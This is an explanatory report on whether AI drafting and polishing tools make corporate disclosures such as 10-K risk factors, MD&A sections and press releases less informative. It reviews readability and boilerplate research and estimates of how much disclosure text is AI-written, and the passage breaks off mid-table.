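# Can AI drafting assistants make organisational disclosures less informative while sounding more consistent?

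## What makes a disclosure informative, and how can smoother text say less?

A disclosure is a document, such as a company's annual report, that an organisation uses to inform outsiders about itself. Companies, public bodies and AI developers now draft and polish these documents with assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which are built on large language models. Investors, analysts and regulators draw conclusions from an organisation's choice of words as well as from its figures, so an assistant that makes the wording more fluent and regular may remove some of the information those readers use.

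### The documents and their readers

Public companies in the United States file an annual report, the Form 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Besides the financial statements, it has two long narrative parts, one of which is the list of risk factors. The rule for this list, reproduced in FindLaw's *(Item 105) Risk factors* (2025), requires a company to discuss the material factors that make an investment in it speculative or risky, and to explain how each one affects the company. The rule discourages companies from listing risks that could apply to any company, and requires any they do include to appear at the end of the section under the heading "General Risk Factors".

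The other part is management's discussion and analysis of results, or MD&A. Deloitte's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations (MD&A)* quotes its official purpose, which includes an evaluation of the "amounts and certainty of cash flows", and adds that investors should learn management's own perspective on the business. Because certainty is part of the required content, a phrase that makes a forecast sound firmer or weaker directly affects the information the MD&A is meant to provide.

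Companies also publish results in press releases and discuss them on earnings calls, where executives usually read from a script before taking analysts' questions. A newer kind of disclosure is the AI developer's safety report, which describes the tests the developer ran on a model and the risks it found. Falcon Windsor and Insig AI's guide to using AI in corporate reporting, *Your precocious intern* (2025), defines "reporting" as any narrative statement to the market that investors and others rely on to make decisions.

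The legal scholar Chiu (2025), in *Using generative artificial intelligence in corporate narrative reporting*, lists pension funds, insurers, asset managers, research analysts, rating agencies, financial journalists and the advisers who recommend how shareholders should vote among the readers of corporate reports. Regulators check the reports for signs of misstatement, and social-media personalities pass on their own versions to small investors. Many of these readers now use language models to process the reports.

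All of these readers have a lot of text to get through. In its 2020 rule on risk factors, the SEC estimated that about 40 percent of filers would exceed a 15-page threshold for that section. SEC chairman Atkins (2026) complained in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* that the agency's narrative disclosure requirements produce a great deal of plainly immaterial information along with the material, and he ordered a review of the whole regulation. So there is a serious case for clearer and shorter text, and it predates language models.

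### From business unit to board

PwC's *Disclosure committee essentials* (2026) describes how companies usually divide the work of preparing a 10-K. The heads of business units and of functions such as finance, legal and compliance supply information about their own areas. At some companies they also sign internal statements that the information is complete and that they have reported any known problems. A disclosure committee then reviews the draft. Its members may include the controller, the general counsel, the head of risk, the investor relations officer and people from the business units. The chief executive and chief financial officer sign the certifications required by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

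The law does not require a disclosure committee, though the SEC recommends one. According to Bujno's *Aligning the disclosure committee in the era of disclosure*, the committee exists to help the two executives prepare filings for review and approval by the audit committee, the part of the board that oversees financial reporting. The accounting firm EY reports that in-house lawyers increasingly coordinate this work, and that the two committees interact little at most organisations. PwC suggests that audit committees ask about "close calls" in the disclosure committee's discussions. If they don't ask, an awkward qualification in the draft may be the only sign of the debate that reaches the board.

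People can use an AI assistant at several points in this chain. Chiu describes companies using one to sort raw material, such as customer complaints and records of dealings with campaign groups, into something a writer can use. An assistant can also produce a first draft from that material, or correct and improve sentences that people have already written. This last use is polishing, which means rewriting a draft for fluency and tone under an instruction to keep its meaning. A plant manager may polish a paragraph before sending it to head office, and the investor relations team may polish the whole document the week before publication. Chiu notes that employees also use these tools without any official policy, so the people who sign the document may not know which paragraphs a model has rewritten, or how many times.

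### Informative, and consistent

A text is informative if it changes what an idealised reader, one who revises beliefs by the rules of probability, would believe about the organisation. *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) measures the information in a piece of news by the change from the belief a person held before it (the prior) to the belief they hold afterwards (the posterior). News that leaves beliefs unchanged contains no information, however long or well written it is. The paper also requires any measure of information to match the value of the news to someone with a decision to make.

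American securities law uses a similar test. Under the Supreme Court's standard, which the SEC restated in 2020, a fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would matter to a reasonable investor's decision about a vote or an investment. An omitted fact is material if it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. Both the economists and the court focus on the reader's decision, which is a separate matter from how easy the text is to read. The two can move in opposite directions, as Esade's *When AI writes risk* argues about AI-assisted risk sections.

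How informative a disclosure is also depends on what the reader already knows. In an example from the online forum LessWrong, someone tells two people the age of one of them, and only the other learns anything. Similarly, a pensioner with shares in a company may learn a lot from the annual report's paragraph about a crisis, while a director who was on the board at the time learns nothing from it.

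A signal is any feature of a text, including its wording, that varies with the true state of the organisation, whether or not the writer intends it to. A figure for overdue debts is a signal. A hedge is a word or phrase that makes a claim less certain, such as "may", "suggests" or "we believe". Hedging is also a signal if the company does it more when things are going badly, or less, as long as readers know which.

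Boilerplate is standard wording that would fit many organisations or many years equally well. It has little value as a signal because readers would expect to find it whatever the state of the company. In *Should Companies Be Using AI to Draft Their Proxy?*, the law firm Cooley gives the example of an AI system that explains a chief executive's pay rise as "reflecting strong company performance", a phrase that could appear in the disclosures of almost any company that had a good year and many that did not.

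"Consistent" also needs defining, because people apply it to reports in three senses. It can mean that a report matches the facts. It can mean that the report agrees with other documents, so that its risk factors do not contradict the earnings call or last year's filing. Or it can mean that the report keeps the same voice and level of confidence throughout.

Making a report accurate requires finding out the facts, and making it agree with other documents requires comparing them and knowing which is right when they conflict. An editor can make the tone even using only the draft. Hurried readers notice this kind of consistency first and can easily mistake it for the other two. Falcon Windsor and Insig AI report that when a company uses AI, readers want to be sure that the information remains accurate and that the opinions remain those of the people responsible for them, but an even tone is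 not evidence of either.

### A worked example

Suppose a company is building a plant due to open in June, and the project has a 30 percent chance of being in serious trouble. Nobody has decided to announce a delay, but trouble affects how people write. The draft annual report contains a hedge ("we believe the plant should open in June") 80 percent of the time if the project is in serious trouble and 20 percent of the time if it isn't. Without the hedge, it reads "the plant is due to open in June". These probabilities are invented, and we assume the annual report's reader knows them.

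Among 100 such companies, 30 would be in trouble, and 24 of those would hedge. Of the 70 not in trouble, 14 would hedge. A reader who sees a hedge is therefore looking at one of 38 companies, of which 24 are in trouble, and should raise the estimated probability of trouble from 0.3 to about 0.63. A reader who sees no hedge is looking at one of the other 62, of which six are in trouble, and should lower the estimate to about 0.10.

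Entropy puts a number on this. For a probability p of trouble, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

in units called bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin before anyone looks at it. At the prior of 0.3 the reader's uncertainty is 0.881 bits. After reading, it averages 0.645 bits over the 38 companies that hedge and the 62 that do not. The difference, about 0.24 bits, is the information the hedge carries. (Frankel and Kamenica prove that the average fall in entropy equals the average information generated, if one measures the information by the matching formula.) Curiously, the reader who sees the hedge ends up with more entropy than before, 0.95 bits, because 0.63 is nearer to an even chance than 0.3 is. That reader has learned something and is less sure as a result.

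Now an AI assistant polishes all 100 drafts. It removes most of the hedges and adds an occasional one for courtesy, which leaves hedges in three of the 30 drafts from companies in trouble and seven of the 70 from companies that are not, or 10 percent of each group. Three of the ten companies with a hedge are in trouble, as are 27 of the 90 without one, so the reader's estimate of the probability of trouble stays at 0.3 either way. Hedges no longer help the reader tell which companies are in trouble, although no sentence is false, because the plant is due to open in June.

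Putting "may" into every draft has the same effect. All 30 companies in trouble now hedge and so do the other 70, so readers can't use the word to tell them apart. Companies also have a legal motive to hedge in good years and bad. A commenter reminded the SEC in 2020 that they use risk factors to supply the "meaningful cautionary language" that helps to protect their forecasts in shareholder lawsuits. In both cases, readers learn from the difference between the two groups' rates of hedging, and little from the total number of hedges.

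| What happens to the draft | Hedge rate, company in trouble | Hedge rate, company not in trouble | Reader's estimate after a hedge | Reader's estimate after no hedge | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 20% | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Editor deletes half the hedges at random | 40% | 10% | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Polishing leaves hedges in a tenth of drafts | 10% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
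| Editor adds "may" to every draft | 100% | 100% | 0.30 | does not arise | 0 |

Random deletion is perhaps the most realistic case. A hedge that survives is as informative as before, but the absence of a hedge is less informative because one may have been deleted. Deleting half of the hedges removes about two thirds of the information.

Polishing can leave shareholders who act on the report worse off. Suppose a shareholder gains $1,000 by selling if the company is in trouble and loses $1,000 by selling if it is not. With the original drafts, the shareholder sells on seeing a hedge and holds otherwise, for an average gain of $100 per company. With the polished drafts, a shareholder who knows about the polishing always holds and gains nothing. One who does not know keeps selling at every hedge, though hedges no longer indicate trouble, and loses an average of $40 per company. In the 90 cases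 without a hedge, this shareholder also puts the chance of trouble at 0.1, when it is really 0.3.

### How far the example reaches

Economists call this kind of processing garbling. The new text depends only on the old text and chance, so it has no other connection with the state of the company. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) restates a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell that any rational decision maker does at least as well with the original source as with the garbled one, whatever the decision. Equivalently, the original source spreads readers' posteriors more widely around the same average than the garbled one does. In the example above, the original source gave posteriors of 0.63 and 0.10 around an average of 0.3.

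The theorem applies only to an assistant that works from the draft alone. An assistant that also has the company's complaints database can add facts that the human writer missed, which may make the report more informative. Blackwell's decision maker also reads everything and extracts all the information without effort. A real analyst with a dozen filings to read in a day might learn more from a clean text that contains slightly less information. Finally, the example was constructed so that the hedge was a good signal. If real companies hedge at the same rate whether or not they are in trouble, deleting their hedges removes no information.

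Chiu recommends human checking as a safeguard, but warns that people tend to rely too much on automated output. Comparing the text with the facts will catch an invented figure, but even an attentive checker will not notice a missing "we believe" in a sentence that is true without it, unless they also have the earlier draft and ask why the phrase was there.

Polishing could deprive readers of information in three main ways. It could flatten tone, so that a bad year sounds much like a good one. It could delete hedges or spread them evenly. It could also hide disagreement. For example, if the engineers write that a repair will take two years and the finance department writes one, a smooth draft may promise completion "in due course", and the board and investors never learn that there were two views. Each of these effects needs its own empirical test, which must show that the feature varied with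 the true state of the organisation before the edit and varies less with it afterwards. Counting deleted hedges tests only the second condition.

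## What did readability and boilerplate reveal about company reports before AI drafting?

Long before language models could draft company reports, researchers were testing whether the reports' wording varied with company performance. Their results are the baseline for any claim about AI drafting. The first studies were small. *Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence* (Li, 2008) notes that only two of the 32 studies in a standard review had samples of more than 100. But from 1994 SEC filings were available electronically, and researchers could score tens of thousands of them with a short program.

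### The Fog index

Most of this work relies on the Fog index, a formula by Robert Gunning that uses only the length of sentences and words:

Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of complex words),

where a complex word is one with three or more syllables. The score estimates how many years of formal education a reader of average intelligence needs to understand the text at first reading. On the usual scale, 12 to 14 is ideal, 14 to 18 is difficult, and 18 or more is unreadable.

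Suppose the company with the unfinished plant writes: "Commissioning of the Rotterdam facility will slip from June to September because two pumps failed inspection. Remediation will cost approximately four million dollars." That is 23 words in two sentences, or 11.5 words per sentence. Seven of the words, or 30.4 percent, have at least three syllables ("commissioning", "Rotterdam", "facility", "September", "inspection", "remediation" and "approximately"). The Fog index is 0.4 × (11.5 + 30.4), or 16.8.

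An editor might simplify this to: "The Rotterdam plant will open in September, not June, because two pumps failed a test. The repair will cost about four million dollars." The passage still has two sentences and 23 words, but only "Rotterdam" and "September" are complex, so the Fog index falls to 8.1 without losing any facts. The SEC sought this kind of improvement in 1998, when it adopted rules requiring short sentences, everyday words and the active voice in parts of the prospectuses that companies issue to sell shares.

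A third version reads: "We are building a new plant. The work is going well, and we look forward to the day it opens." It has 20 words, none of them complex, and a Fog index of 4.0, the best of the three. However, shareholders would learn nothing from it about the delay or the cost.

### Foggy reports and fragile profits

Li calculated the Fog index of 55,719 annual reports filed between 1994 and 2004. The average was 19.4, compared with 15.2 for the *Wall Street Journal*'s editorials of June 2005. He wanted to know whether the reports that scored highest, and so were hardest to read, came from companies with something to hide. Obfuscation is writing that makes unfavourable facts harder to find or understand, whether or not anyone intends it. Managers may have a reason to obfuscate deliberately, because share prices may reflect information late or incompletely if investors find it hard to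 extract.

Companies with lower earnings wrote reports with higher Fog scores, but the difference was tiny. An increase in earnings from the 25th percentile (roughly zero) to the 75th (11 percent of assets) went with a drop of about 0.05 in the Fog index. Companies that made a loss scored 0.16 higher than those that made a profit. The gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the Fog index was 1.7 points, so readers could not have identified a loss-making company by its Fog score. This is unsurprising, because long sentences can hardly hide a loss that appears in the accounts in the same document.

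Li found a larger effect on earnings persistence, the extent to which this year's earnings carry over into later years. Among profitable companies, going from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the Fog index reduced persistence by 0.05 after one year, or about five cents per dollar of profit, and by 0.07 after two. That is as large as the effect of accruals (the part of profit not yet received as cash), which accountants have long treated as a warning sign. Among companies with losses, however, the Fog index did not help predict whether the losses would last.

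Li also used software designed by psychologists to count particular kinds of word in the MD&A sections. Profits were less persistent at companies that used more causal words, such as "because", or more future-tense verbs, and more persistent at companies that used more positive emotion words relative to negative ones. These effects were nearly as large as that of the Fog index. Research on liars had led Li to expect struggling companies to use fewer first-person pronouns and fewer words such as "except" and "without", but they used more of both. He called this part of the work preliminary because the psychologists had studied individuals, while lawyers and management teams write annual reports.

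None of this proves that managers were hiding anything. A one-off gain may take longer to explain than steady sales. Li found, however, that the link between hard-to-read reports and short-lived profits was stronger where executives held more unexercised share options, which give them a motive to delay bad news. Bloomfield (2008), in *Discussion of "Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence"*, discussed alternative explanations for the results. Li also found no relationship between the Fog index and share returns over the following four years. If investors already understood what a hard-to-read report implied, managers gained little by writing one, and Li admitted that their reason for doing so remained a puzzle.

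### What the formula counts

Loughran and McDonald (2014), in *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures*, argued that the Fog index is a poor measure for business documents. Sentence length is reasonable to measure, but programs have trouble finding where sentences begin and end in a financial filing. The count of complex words is a worse measure because the most frequent ones in 10-Ks are words like "company", "operations" and "management", which no investor needs to look up.

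In the plain-English version of the plant example, the only two complex words were "Rotterdam" and "September". Replacing them with "Dutch" and "the fall" would lower the Fog index further but tell the reader less. Names and dates are often long words, so a writer who edits for a better score has some incentive to remove them.

Loughran and McDonald proposed a cruder measure of readability, the size of the complete text file that a company submits to the SEC. They define readability as the effective communication of information relevant to a company's value. Quartz's *The fatter a company's annual report, the shakier its stock price* reported that their sample contained more than 66,000 annual reports filed since 1994. After controlling for other variables, they found that larger files predicted more volatile share prices, larger earnings surprises in either direction and more disagreement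 among analysts after the filing. They concluded that the SEC should worry less about style, which hardly differs from one 10-K to the next, and encourage companies to write concisely.

File size is easy to calculate and hard to dispute, but a file can be large either because the company is long-winded or because it has a lot to report. Loughran and McDonald do not think that the companies' complexity explains their results. Still, nobody could have used file size to detect the problem with the third version of the plant notice, which is the shortest.

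In *Primacy of Numbers*, Siano and Wysocki examined the quantity of numbers in the prose of MD&A sections from 1994 to 2017, which neither measure captures. They found that this quantity largely accounted for the earlier results on readability. If they are right, part of what researchers had attributed to sentence and word length was due to differences in how much companies quantified.

### Complexity that informs

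A drug company explaining a failed trial will use long words even if it is being candid. Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018), in *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, therefore divided complex language into a component that informs and one that obfuscates. They used earnings calls, on which managers and analysts discuss the same business. The sample was 60,172 calls between 2002 and 2011, according to Arnold's (2018) digest of the paper.

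Analysts have little reason to make their own questions obscure, so the Fog index of the questions indicates how much technical language the subject needs. The researchers used it, along with measures of business complexity, to predict the Fog index of the managers' language. The predicted amount is the information component and the rest is the obfuscation component. If the questions and the complexity of the business predict a Fog index of 14 and the managers score 16, two points count as obfuscation.

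Bushee and colleagues found that a larger information component went with less information asymmetry, the gap between what some traders know and what others know, while a larger obfuscation component went with more. They measured this gap by how far a share's price moves for a given amount of trading. Arnold reports that obfuscation reduced liquidity, the ease of trading the shares, by as much as 12 percent at median values. Even in poorly performing companies' reports, part of the complex language was informative, so a complex report is not necessarily evasive.

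Bushee and Huang (2024), in *Do Analysts and Investors Efficiently Respond to Managerial Linguistic Complexity*, applied the same method to almost 30,000 calls between 2006 and 2016. Earnings in the next year grew more after calls with a large information component and less after calls with a large obfuscation component. Analysts adjusted their forecasts in the right direction in both cases. Investors marked down the shares of obfuscating companies at once but were slow to mark up those of informative ones.

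The method depends on the analysts being a fair benchmark. Bushee and Huang assume that managers who want to inform draw analysts into asking more complex questions. If they are right, the benchmark partly reflects the managers' own behaviour. A 10-K also contains no analyst questions, so researchers cannot split its language in quite the same way. A review of the field, *The Fog Index in Accounting Research*, finds that readability researchers still struggle to separate difficult language from difficult subjects.

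### Longer, more repetitive and less specific

The readability studies mostly compared companies with one another. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, followed 10-Ks over time, using 75,991 reports by 10,452 companies from 1996 to 2013. Besides length and the Fog index, they measured several other features, including specificity, which is the extent to which a text gives details that apply to one organisation, such as amounts, places, dates and trading partners.

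| Feature | What the program counts | Median report over the whole period | Change from 1996 to 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | All words | 37,370 | From about 23,000 to almost 50,000 |
| Redundancy | Words in sentences that the report repeats verbatim | 2,276 | From about 800 to almost 3,300 |
| Boilerplate | Words in sentences with four-word phrases that are extremely common across companies that year | 10,882 | Tripled |
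| Stickiness | Words in sentences with eight-word phrases from the company's previous report | 22,500 | Tripled |
| Specificity | Named people, places and organisations, times and numbers, per 1,000 words | 51 | Fell |
| Hard information | Informative numbers per 1,000 words | 18 | Fell |

Length only doubled, so boilerplate and repeated wording took up a growing share of the report. After controls for size, complexity, losses and other company characteristics, specificity fell by 0.74 terms per 1,000 words each year, or about a quarter of the median level over 17 years. By 2013, a reader needed 21.6 years of formal education to fully understand the median 10-K, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Ever-Expanding 10-K*.

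In Dyer and colleagues' later sample, which overlaps with Li's, reports from loss-making companies again had a Fog index about 0.16 higher than those from profitable ones, and they used about two fewer specific terms per 1,000 words. The difference in specificity is slightly larger than the difference in the Fog index, relative to how much each measure varies between reports. Both differences are small, but they suggest that vagueness was at least as good a sign of losses as a high Fog index.

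To find out why the reports had grown longer, the researchers used a statistical method that sorts text into topics by which words tend to occur together. Three of the 150 topics accounted for virtually all of the growth: fair values (estimates of what assets are currently worth), internal controls and risk factors. Each grew sharply when regulators introduced a new requirement. The text on all three was unusually repetitive and unspecific, and companies to which a requirement was less relevant often met it with especially generic text. When a rule makes every company discuss a subject, some will have nothing to report, and standard wording is the easiest way for them to comply.

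Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, advised caution in drawing strong conclusions from any single finding in such a broad study, and the original researchers did not test whether readers found the newer reports less useful. The trends still matter for later research because reports became more alike and less specific for nearly two decades without the use of language models, so a further rise in boilerplate since 2022 would not by itself show that AI caused it.

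In *Bloated Disclosures*, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to summarise a random fifth of the MD&A sections and earnings calls from 2009 to 2020. They defined "bloat" as the proportion by which the summary was shorter than the original, so a 4,000-word text with a 1,000-word summary would score 0.75. They reported that bloat was higher at companies with losses and was associated with less efficient share prices, and that the summaries explained market reactions better than the full documents did.

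Those findings no longer stand, because the authors withdrew the paper from the preprint server arXiv on 9 October 2025 when a co-author's replication did not support the results. A January 2024 draft had already warned readers that the authors were re-evaluating their data, methods and conclusions. The paper's definition of bloat is also questionable for this report, because it treats whatever the model leaves out as surplus, which could include a hedge that careful readers would find informative.

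### Specific risk factors

Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, tested whether specific details in risk factors matter to investors. They used a computer program to count the names of people, places and organisations, along with percentages, sums of money, times and dates, and divided the total by the number of words in the risk-factor section. "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" contains two such terms, while a sentence saying that one of the company's geographic segments depends on one supplier contains none. Accounting students scored a sample of risk factors by hand, and their scores agreed closely with the computed scores.

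When risk factors were more specific, share prices moved further in either direction in the three days around the filing, and trading volume was higher. The size of the price movement is a reasonable sign of how informative the text was. The researchers also tested whether companies with specific risk factors are simply the kind whose filings move prices. They matched each company's 2006 specificity score to market reactions from 2001 to 2004, before the SEC required the section, and found no relationship.

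Hope and colleagues also studied analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley, who have to publish an optimistic and a pessimistic valuation of each company as well as their main one. If the analysts understand a company's risks, a wide gap between the optimistic and pessimistic valuations should precede a large surprise in the share price. They found this pattern only among companies that disclosed more specific risk factors.

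Companies with more to lose from informing competitors had good reason to be vague, and they wrote less specific risk factors. The effects of specificity on prices and trading volume appeared only among companies where this concern was weak. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures* found in experiments that specific detail about the causes of a risk made people more willing to invest, while specific detail about its consequences made them less willing. A more basic limitation is that the specificity measure counts an irrelevant date as much as the size of an expected loss.

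### When the wording changes

When a company changes text that it usually repeats, the change can be informative. In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) compared companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with their earlier ones. They calculated that an investor who bought shares in companies that had barely changed their wording, and bet against those that had changed it a lot, would have earned between 0.34 and 0.58 percent a month more than standard measures of risk could explain. The paper's best-known figure, 1.88 percent a month, applies only to changes in the risk factors section.

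Prices did not react when the reports came out, but moved months later, when news or earnings revealed what the new wording had suggested. Changes in wording also predicted lower profits and bankruptcies. Of these changes, 86 percent were negative, and the 14 percent with a positive tone preceded gains.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the medical company Baxter and its Colleague infusion pump. In its report for 2008, Baxter warned that "additional charges" related to the pump might be required. The report for 2009 changed this to "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments", and mentioned recalls 50 percent more often. Baxter filed the 2009 report on 23 February 2010, and the share price did not move. In late April, the *New York Times* reported that the US Food and Drug Administration was tightening its rules for such pumps. In early May, it reported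 that Baxter had to recall its own. The shares lost more than 20 percent in about two weeks.

The authors chose this case with hindsight, but it shows how small an informative change can be. Both versions of the sentence contain hedges ("it is possible" and "may"), so counting hedges would have shown no difference, but someone comparing the two reports would have noticed the word "substantial".

Li, by contrast, found no link between readability and later returns. The Fog index describes a whole document, and much of a company's score reflects its industry and its lawyers' habits. Comparing a company's report with its own report from the previous year removes most of that influence. Hope and colleagues studied a different question, the immediate price reaction to filings. Prices can move more than usual around more specific filings while investors still overlook what has changed since last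 year.

### The case for standard wording

Boilerplate makes it easier for readers to compare this year's report with last year's, because most of the text stays the same. An assistant that rephrased the whole document each year would create hundreds of changes unrelated to the business, and readers could easily miss an important change among them.

Standard wording should also help readers compare companies. If two banks describe their overdue loans in the same terms and the same order, an analyst can compare the figures directly. *Financial statement comparability and managers linguistic choices in conference calls* (2023) cites earlier research showing that comparable financial statements help outsiders obtain and process information about a company. That research concerns the accounts, so it does not show that similar prose has the same benefit. Readers can compare overdue loans when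 two companies define them the same way, but they learn nothing about how the companies differ when both say they "face credit risk in the ordinary course of business".

Evidence from outside the United States suggests that companies can follow common standards without resorting to boilerplate. Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2014), in *Textual Analysis and International Financial Reporting*, studied the annual reports of more than 15,000 companies in 42 countries between 1998 and 2011. When countries made international accounting standards compulsory, companies disclosed more and used less boilerplate. Companies with more boilerplate also had less liquid shares, fewer analysts following them and fewer institutional shareholders, though there may be other reasons for this. On balance, there is a strong case for standardising definitions, headings and the order of topics, but a weak one for standardising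 what a company says about its own position.

### Easy reading as a warning sign

In nearly all the readability research, a report was suspicious if it was hard to read. That made some sense when people wrote every sentence, because explaining a messy year clearly takes effort, and a manager with something to hide had little reason to make that effort. With a language model, a company can produce fluent prose with almost no effort, whether or not the draft contains any facts. Researchers have already found AI-drafted risk factors that were easier to read and less specific.

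Easy text may also make readers less careful. The American Accounting Association (2017) described a study by Asay, Elliott and Rennekamp in which investors given a less readable disclosure relied more on outside information. A readable disclosure could lead them to rely too much on the company's own account and make them less likely to look elsewhere, even when it leaves out details they need.

By Hope and colleagues' method, the first two notices about the Rotterdam plant each contain four specific terms (Rotterdam, June, September and four million dollars), and the third contains none. An analyst screening reports for a high Fog index would flag the first notice, although it gives the length, cause and cost of the delay, and would pass the third.

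## How much disclosure is drafted with AI, and how do researchers know?

Company reports were becoming longer and less specific well before anyone could draft them with a language model, so a study of AI's effect on disclosures has to establish which texts involved AI. Companies seldom volunteer this. Maurer reports in the *Wall Street Journal* article *AI Is Co-Writing Financial Reports. Here's Why That Matters* that US companies must disclose AI use that is material to their business, but no specific rule requires them to tell investors whether AI helped write a financial report. Researchers therefore have to estimate AI use from the text. Some estimate what share of a large collection of documents came from a model by comparing the collection's words with those that people and models typically use. Others run a detector on each passage and count the ones it flags.

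### Estimating the share in a whole collection

The crudest evidence is the frequency of phrases that chatbots are known to favour. Fortune (2026) reports that the magazine *Barron's* searched documents from large US companies for sentences on the pattern "not just this, it's that", and found them in 49 documents in 2023, 100 in 2024 and 208 in 2025. Two of the companies, the bank Citizens Financial Group and the software maker Synopsys, confirmed that their communications teams use AI. But people also write such sentences, so the count cannot show how much text a model wrote.

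Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, used word frequencies to estimate how much press release text was written with AI. They took press releases from before ChatGPT as samples of human writing. To get AI writing on the same subjects, they had a model reduce human texts to outlines and then expand the outlines into full texts. They counted how often each word occurred in the two sets and treated later press releases as a mixture of both.

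Suppose that the word "underscores" occurs in 1 percent of human sentences and 11 percent of AI sentences (these figures are invented). A month's press releases contain 10,000 sentences, and 300 of them, or 3 percent, include the word. If α is the share of sentences that came from AI, then

0.03 = (1 − α) × 0.01 + α × 0.11,

which gives α = 0.2, or 20 percent.

Other words will give slightly different estimates. If "said" occurs in 6 percent of human sentences, 2 percent of AI sentences and 5.4 percent of the new ones, the estimated AI share is 15 percent. The method produces a single estimate by choosing the value of α that makes the whole month's text most probable. "Underscores" separates human from AI writing more sharply than "said" does, so it has more influence, and the combined estimate would be a little under 20 percent.

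The estimate does not show which sentences the AI wrote. If AI wrote 20 percent of 10,000 sentences, "underscores" would appear in 220 of the 2,000 AI sentences and 80 of the 8,000 human ones. The other 1,780 AI sentences would not contain the word. An estimate can therefore be accurate for a month of press releases but useless for judging one company's releases.

The method also assumes that people and models keep using words at the same rates. If people start to copy chatbots and use "underscores" in 2 percent of their own sentences, a true share of 20 percent will look like 28 percent. If a newer model uses the word in only 6 percent of sentences, the same true share will look like 10 percent.

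### Press releases

Liang and colleagues applied the method to 537,413 corporate press releases from January 2022 to September 2024, and to 15,919 releases by United Nations country teams. The AI share of sentences on the distribution service Newswire reached 24.3 percent in December 2023 and was 23.8 percent in September 2024. On PR Newswire, a rival that serves many large corporations, it was 16.5 percent. The share in UN releases rose from 3.1 percent in early 2023 to 13.7 percent in the third quarter of 2024.

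The highest of these figures, 24 percent, is also the best known. It is a share of the text on one service, but Scimex's *Nearly a quarter of corporate press releases are probably written by AI* applies it to press releases on the major US platforms in general. The researchers also had the fewest releases from that service after ChatGPT's launch.

To check the method, the researchers mixed human releases from 2022 with AI versions in known proportions, from zero to 25 percent. The estimates were always too high, by at most 3.3 percentage points. For example, the method estimated 2.9 percent for a PR Newswire batch with no AI text and 18 percent for one with 15 percent. If the same error applied in 2024, the true shares would be about 21 percent for Newswire, 13 percent for PR Newswire and 11 percent for the UN.

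Even so, Liang and colleagues suggest reading their results as a lower bound, because the method can't reliably detect AI text that people have edited heavily or that closely imitates human writing. The check with known mixtures doesn't measure how much of this text the method misses, because it used text that a model had generated. A press officer who asks a model to smooth the second paragraph of a draft will leave fewer traces than fully generated text does.

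In all the kinds of text the researchers studied, the estimated share of text drafted with AI grew rapidly in 2023, then levelled off or grew much more slowly. Perhaps most of the companies that wanted to use AI were already doing so, or perhaps text from newer models was harder to recognise. When the researchers repeated the press release analysis with AI samples from two versions of GPT-4, they found the same pattern over time and slightly higher shares with the newest model. This is some evidence against the second explanation.

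More recent figures point to renewed growth. Aerts (2026), in *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written*, reports that 48 percent of PR Newswire releases in June 2026 contained AI-generated text, roughly double the rate a year earlier. Aerts wrote the article for Pangram Labs, which sells the detector used for the count. The 48 percent counts every release with any AI text, so it is not comparable with the earlier 16.5 percent, which is a share of sentences. If AI wrote a third of the sentences in each of those releases, its share of all sentences would be 16 percent, about the same as in 2024. The doubling in Pangram's own figures is therefore better evidence of growth than the difference between the two studies' figures.

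### Financial disclosures

The main study of AI writing in financial disclosures is Blankespoor, deHaan and Li's *Generative AI in Financial Reporting* (listed under 2026 on EconPapers' *Journal of Accounting Research* page). The researchers used a commercial detector, which they first tested on this kind of document. It reliably identified even very small amounts of AI writing in realistic samples.

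They needed that test because AI text is still rare in financial disclosures, so a detector can wrongly flag more human passages than it correctly flags AI ones. Suppose AI wrote 40 passages out of 1,000. A detector that catches 36 of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the human passages will flag another 48. A researcher who counted every flagged passage as AI-written would report an AI share of 8.4 percent, about twice the true figure. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.5 percent of human passages, the estimate would be about 4.1 percent.

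Blankespoor and colleagues examined earnings press releases, prepared remarks on earnings calls, risk factors, management's discussion and analysis sections, and IPO filings. They found statistically significant AI use in all five, with AI writing up to 4.5 percent of new text in 2024. Filings with more AI text also differed systematically in their language.

In *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure*, Irons (2025) examined earnings calls and found that text classified by two commercial detectors as wholly or partly AI-generated had a more positive tone, expressed less uncertainty and contained more statements about the future. *More Than Human*, a study of calls from 2015 to 2024, also found a more positive tone in AI-generated language. Both studies compare texts, so neither result shows that AI made a given company's script more positive. Companies that use AI may differ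 from those that don't. For example, Irons found AI-like text more often in smaller and younger companies, which may have more growth to talk about.

Irons also compared executives' prepared remarks with their answers to analysts' questions. After the release of GPT-4 in early 2023, AI-like text became more common in the prepared remarks but not in the answers. If corporate language in general had become more like chatbot prose, the answers should have changed too. This is good evidence that the detectors were picking up AI drafting, although executives might adopt a new business style more slowly in spoken answers than in scripts.

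### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Documents | What the figure measures | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Newswire releases | Share of sentences | September 2024 | 23.8% |
| Liang and colleagues | PR Newswire releases | Share of sentences | September 2024 | 16.5% |
| Liang and colleagues | UN country team releases | Share of sentences | Third quarter of 2024 | 13.7% |
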